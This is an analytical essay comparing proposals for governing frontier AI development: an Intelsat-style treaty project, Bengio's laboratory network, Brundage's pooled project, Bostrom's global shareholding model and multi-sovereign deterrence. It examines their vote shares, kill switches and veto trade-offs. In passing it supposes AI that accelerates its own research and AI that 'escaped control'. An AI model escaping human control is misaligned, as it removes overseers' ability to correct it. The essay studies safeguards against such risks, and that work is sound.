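The monopoly is meant to give the developer enough of a lead to pause for a few months if AI started to speed up its own development. The developer could also put off military uses of AI.

Forethought would rely on a coalition of democracies to stop any one country from taking over. Each member would fear the others and insist on checks. Few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so although one country might elect one who does, most members of a coalition probably would not.

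The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is just as essential, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty attached to the plan sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. The project could approve exceptions, as long as inspectors could check that the new model would not automate AI research. Countries that respected the limit would get a share of the profits and access to some of the models, and those that broke it would lose all AI-related trade.

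Forethought's 2024 research note opposed merging the Western developers. The newer plan tentatively favours an international project over an American government project, a UN project or regulated companies, but acknowledges that, compared with regulated companies, centralisation could lead to "concentration and abuse of power". In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the plan with footnotes, the author says they have become more hesitant since first writing it. AI may speed up its own development less than the author had expected, and companies may solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would reduce the need for a monopoly.

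### Who could pass or block a decision

The United States would own 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The project would reserve 10 per cent for countries in good standing, dividing half of it equally and half by population. It would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their shares.

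Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. If countries owned all the shares and used all their votes:

- The United States could block any major decision, because everyone else together would have only 48 per cent.
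- Any four founders could block one too, even four small ones with less than 8 per cent of the votes.
- The nine founders together would have 67 per cent, just over two-thirds, so they could pass a major decision even if every other country in the world opposed it.

In that last case the founders would have to be almost unanimous, since losing a third of a percentage point would leave them short. This would give a country like New Zealand some bargaining power, unless the United States could find a few friendly votes outside the group. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get about 1 per cent of the shares for free. Forethought concedes that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population but defends it as possibly the only feasible one.

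The totals change if some of the shares carry no votes. Companies might buy the 23 per cent, and at the start nobody would have bought it yet. It is also unclear whether the reserved 10 per cent would carry votes, since many of its owners would not be members. If the project counted only the votes that countries could actually cast, they would divide like this:

| Shares that carry votes | United States | Other eight founders | Everyone else |
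|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| All except the reserved 10% | 58% | 17% | 26% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 68% | 19% | 13% |
| Only the founders' shares | 78% | 22% | 0% |

In the last two cases the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself, so the only check on it would be the need for five other founders to agree. The draft treaty leaves out that check and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Read literally, it could let the United States choose the contractors, release a model and amend the treaty on its own until the project had sold enough shares. Better drafting would easily fix this.

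A more serious gap is that the list of major decisions does not include starting a larger training run. Members would need two-thirds of the votes to adopt a policy on scaling up safely, but within that policy the United States could decide alone when to build the next model.

Votes matter only if the strongest member respects them, so Forethought adds physical checks. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to "kill switches" that shut the data centres down. If technically possible, the project would encrypt its models' parameters so that nobody could read them without the consent of six founders.

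One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, which the footnotes mention as an option. Its simplest form uses a straight line. Suppose the key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and two people each know a different point elsewhere on the line. Together they can draw the line and find the key, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so neither can find it alone. A more complicated curve can require six points instead of two.

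However, a data centre has to decrypt a model to run it, so this would protect stored copies better than copies in use. Brundage points out that the most secure parts of current chips are too small to hold a full-size model.

The American government might also refuse to let other countries switch off its data centres. Forethought suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their shares, the eight founders besides the United States could destroy less than a quarter of them, and an American government that had seized the project could continue it with the rest.

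### What the plan takes from Intelsat

The satellite consortium Intelsat inspired the weighted votes, the use of private contractors and the idea of starting with a small group. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. Forethought considers Intelsat proof that countries can jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value.

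Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-wrote the racing model, describes Intelsat's rules in an appendix to a rival proposal, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025). Members' votes depended on both their investment and their use of the network, and a second body gave each country one vote. Some decisions needed more than a simple majority, and there were regional quotas.

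The United States dominated Intelsat at first, with 61 per cent of the shares in 1964, but under the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. Like Intelsat's first agreements, Forethought's draft treaty is temporary, and members would have to replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

This timing is risky. Satellites could not make the United States independent of its partners, so it still had reasons to compromise in 1973. Five years after AGI, a government with 52 per cent of the votes and half the data centres might no longer need anyone's help. The other founders would do better to agree on the later voting rules now, while the United States still needs chip-making machines from them.

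Intelsat is also not a precedent for a monopoly, because the Soviet Union and its allies set up a competing network, Intersputnik, and several countries launched national or regional satellites. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought a project with many member countries would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading. The spread of satellites did little harm, but a leaked model could defeat the purpose of an exclusive project.

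### Several laboratories, or one that grows gradually

In an October 2023 essay in the Journal of Democracy, Yoshua Bengio proposed dividing the research among a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in several countries. They would work on making powerful AI safe and on defending people against AI that had escaped control. Having several laboratories under multilateral oversight would make it harder for one government or company to misuse the work, and if one laboratory failed, the others could continue. Bengio wanted governments to regulate private developers but did not propose a legal monopoly.

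The network would offer real protection against a coup, but it would also give thieves more places to attack and let the companies go on racing. The MAGIC paper's fallback of up to nine coordinated laboratories would reduce the danger of racing by banning everyone else, but it would give the laboratories' common managers more power.

Brundage wants to concentrate AI development in one project but to distribute decisions about it widely. An initially small coalition of companies and countries would:

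1. design secure chips and data centres;
2. do safety research together and agree on a plan for building stronger systems;
3. pool their resources to build AI well beyond human ability;
4. share the benefits worldwide, mostly through weaker versions of the AI.

The coalition would start by pooling computing power, not by banning its competitors. Companies and countries could increase their contributions in turn, with one giving 1 per cent of its computing power, another matching it, and the first then giving 3 per cent. Each could also make its promise conditional on enough others joining. The project could not lead the field until it had more computing power than any one participant kept for itself. If five equally large companies took part, each would have to contribute over a sixth of its computing power to reach that point.

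Brundage suggests that the riskier a decision is, the more people should have to agree to it. The public would help decide how the AI should behave and how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Randomly chosen citizens might make some decisions because they have no company or government to protect, whereas a member with a secret project of its own might vote to slow the joint project while its own caught up.

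He leaves open the voting rules, the legal form and who may sell the results. This may help him recruit members, but it postpones the hardest disputes until after companies have handed over their computing power. He admits that a badly designed project could make the concentration of power much worse, and asks how members could wind it down if it failed.

### Bostrom's worldwide shareholders

Bostrom would keep AI companies and spread their ownership around the world. He thinks established property law may prove more reliable than a treaty organisation invented for AGI. Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would own shares and so have reason to oppose a government that tried to seize the company. Rivals such as China could invest in an American company instead of racing it, though Bostrom does not expect that this would currently persuade them to give up their own projects.

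His Open Global Investment model would work with one company or several. In the single-company version, an American "AGI Corp" might buy its competitors. The government could restrict rivals' access to chips, give the company tax breaks and agree not to enforce competition law against it. No country could own more than a set share, perhaps 20 per cent.

Wide ownership would not necessarily mean wide control. Bostrom suggests, purely as an illustration, that an ordinary share might carry one vote, a second class of share 10, and a third class 1,000. If 1 per cent of the shares were in the third class and the rest were ordinary, the owners of that 1 per cent would have 91 per cent of the votes. He says votes as well as profits should ideally be spread widely, but he would also let founders receive shares of the third class.

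Bostrom argues that his model would still be fairer than an American government project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates that share ownership worldwide has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, because it would leave out 95.8 per cent of the world's people.

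This is a reasonable point against nationalisation, but a much weaker one against a joint project, which could include people in every country. The comparison also equates a share with a vote. An American with no savings would have a vote over a government project but none over AGI Corp, and the richest 1 per cent of people own almost half the world's wealth.

The host government could still regulate the company, forbid a product or halt work on stronger models, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose special taxes on it. Other countries could enforce these promises by sending coded messages to the data centres, which would keep running only as long as enough messages arrived. If nine countries sent messages and the data centres needed at least four, any six countries could shut them down by staying silent. This would protect investors from the government, but it would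 make it harder for voters to take back a company that had become too powerful.

### Letting other states switch the project off

Under multi-sovereign deterrence, an idea that builds partly on MAGIC, member states would rely less on votes than on their ability to stop the project by force. An international organisation would move most of the world's frontier computing power into a few closely watched sites and have the sole right to do advanced AI research. As safety improved, countries would receive computing power to run approved models, perhaps according to their population.

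The organisation would begin with a strong executive modelled on the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries set up in the early 1950s to manage their coal and steel industries jointly. A parliament could dismiss the executive, and a minority of member states could order a pause. The states would also have remote off switches. Using them might require the agreement of about 30 per cent of the states, though the plan leaves open whether to require more than 50 per cent.

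If these switches failed, a state could attack the data centres with missiles. The organisation would build the data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. A state would not need anyone's permission to attack, so this check might work even if the organisation had been taken over. But only countries with suitable missiles could use it, and the country hosting the site might retaliate. If both countries had nuclear weapons, the conflict could be worse than the abuse the attack was meant to stop.

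The remote switches are a better idea, though a minority could use them for blackmail. In a project with 20 members, six could threaten to stop work unless they got a larger share of the benefits. The organisation would also monitor everything its AI systems did in the outside world, which could give it a great deal of information about the people and businesses using them. The switches would not prevent it from misusing that information.

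### A competitor built by middle powers

In November 2025, Bengio and 28 others proposed a joint project that would not have a monopoly, in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). It calls on "AI bridge powers", countries with strong AI researchers but too few resources to keep up alone, to build frontier models together. These countries may fall behind economically and militarily if they avoid American and Chinese AI, but if they buy it, the sellers can cut off their access or copy their data. They cannot rely on openly published models either, since governments may stop companies from publishing the strongest ones.

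The members would own the project and share its costs. It would have a few main sites, and its appointed leaders could act quickly under the members' supervision. Abecassis and colleagues leave the voting rules to the founders. Companies in member countries would get cheap, guaranteed access to the models and could build products on them, and companies elsewhere would carry on as before.

The plan is ambitious given these countries' resources. By the memo's estimates, the other G7 countries together had computing power equal to 79,000 H100s in October 2025, while the United States had 1,079,000. The memo projects that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028 and the data centre for it over $20 billion. Europe's EFAI laboratory plans to raise less than a fifth of the cost of that run. The memo also assumed that Europe would have five gigafactories by 2027, but builders will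 now only start work on them that year.

Abecassis and colleagues hope better methods and good researchers can make up for some of this. They say 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the memo, goes further and says these countries "possess" a majority of the world's top researchers. But the 87 include people who grew up in Europe or India and now work in California, and many may not want to move back.

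Even a laboratory that stayed a little behind the others would give its members more bargaining power and a supplier they could trust. As with any new laboratory, the drawback for safety is that it would add a competitor. It could also do little to slow the others down, except by showing that customers prefer reliable AI.

### What each extra veto costs

The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Owners | Votes | Rivals banned? | Existing companies | Who could stop it |
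|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founding states, other countries and investors | By shares; 52% for the US | Yes, above a limit | Contractors and investors | The US; other founders through vetoes and kill switches |
| Bengio's network | Public laboratories in several countries | Not specified | No | Continue under regulation | Governments that oversee it |
| Brundage's CERN for AI | A coalition of companies and countries | Undecided | Not at first | Join gradually | Undecided |
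| Open Global Investment | Shareholders worldwide | By class of share | Optional | Become the project | The host government; perhaps other states |
| Multi-sovereign deterrence | An international organisation | States can vote for a pause | Yes | Lose most frontier computing power | About 30% of members, or one state with missiles |
| Middle-power laboratory | Member states | Founders decide | No | Continue; members' firms get cheap models | Its members |

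A simple calculation shows why it is hard to choose the right number of vetoes. Suppose the United States hosts a project, eight other countries have switches, and each of the eight decides independently. In a normal year, each has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to shut the project down for a bad reason, such as a trade dispute. If the American government seized the project, each would have a 50 per cent chance of daring to use its switch.

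| Countries needed to stop the project | Chance of a needless shutdown in a year | Chance of stopping a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| One | 34% | Over 99% |
| Three | 0.6% | 86% |
| Six | Less than one in a million | 14% |

Among nine members, a 30 per cent rule would require three countries and a two-thirds rule would require six. Requiring three looks much better if countries decide independently, but they would not. Washington could threaten the other eight at once, and a threat that worked on one would probably work on others. The switches would be more reliable if their owners did not all depend on the United States for defence, as most of the founding countries in Forethought's proposal do.

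More owners make secrecy harder to preserve. Bostrom doubts that an international project could prevent espionage if its staff came from all over the world and some had diplomatic protection. Brundage would limit the damage from a leak by letting most researchers know only part of the design, but recognises this might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

More owners can also slow decisions down. Bostrom compares rapid AI progress to a military campaign, in which commanders must use their judgement because new rules would come too late. The harm from delay depends on whether rival projects are banned. A project with no lawful rivals could spend a month persuading its members without losing ground, provided nobody was cheating, but a middle-power laboratory that did the same would fall further behind. An exclusive project therefore needs outside checks the most and would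 lose the least from the delay they cause.

### What would become of Big Tech

Someone who mainly objects that too few companies control AI could support Bengio's network or the middle-power laboratory, since both would add developers. The laboratory would still depend on American chips. It might also turn a few European companies into national favourites, though they would start far behind the leading developers.

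Multi-sovereign deterrence would take the most from the existing companies. It would suit an opponent of Big Tech who objects to private profit and control, but not one who objects to monopoly itself.

Whether Brundage's plan would favor Big Tech depends on who could sell what the project built. The companies would help found the project, and he suggests they might join for the prestige of becoming "international champions". If they also kept the right to sell the results, the project would amount to a government-backed merger of Big Tech companies. If the project owned the results and licensed them to anyone on equal terms, newcomers could benefit too.

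Bostrom's single-company version would entrench the present companies most openly. Under it, a government could let one of them buy the others, protect that company from competition law and promise never to nationalise it. A reader of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would accept the model only if the existing owners' stakes were greatly diluted and the company spent most of the new money on safety research. These changes would help, but the managers would still run a monopoly. If the model included several companies, it would be close to the present system but with more shareholders.

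Forethought's project would entrench whichever companies won its contracts. The winner, perhaps OpenAI, would have public money for larger training runs than it could otherwise afford, and the law would keep everyone else from competing. The draft treaty also invites companies worth over $1 trillion to invest, most of which are the technology giants that critics want to restrain. These investors would get no votes, and the project would own the models. But Bostrom points out that American arms manufacturers protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in important electoral districts, and AI contractors could do the same.

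An opponent of Big Tech might accept such a project if the contracts were short, several companies could bid, and the public permanently owned the models. The draft treaty does not guarantee permanent public ownership, since a two-thirds vote could transfer the rights to a private company. Intelsat began as a consortium of governments, but its members eventually privatised it, and its shares traded publicly from 2013 to 2020.
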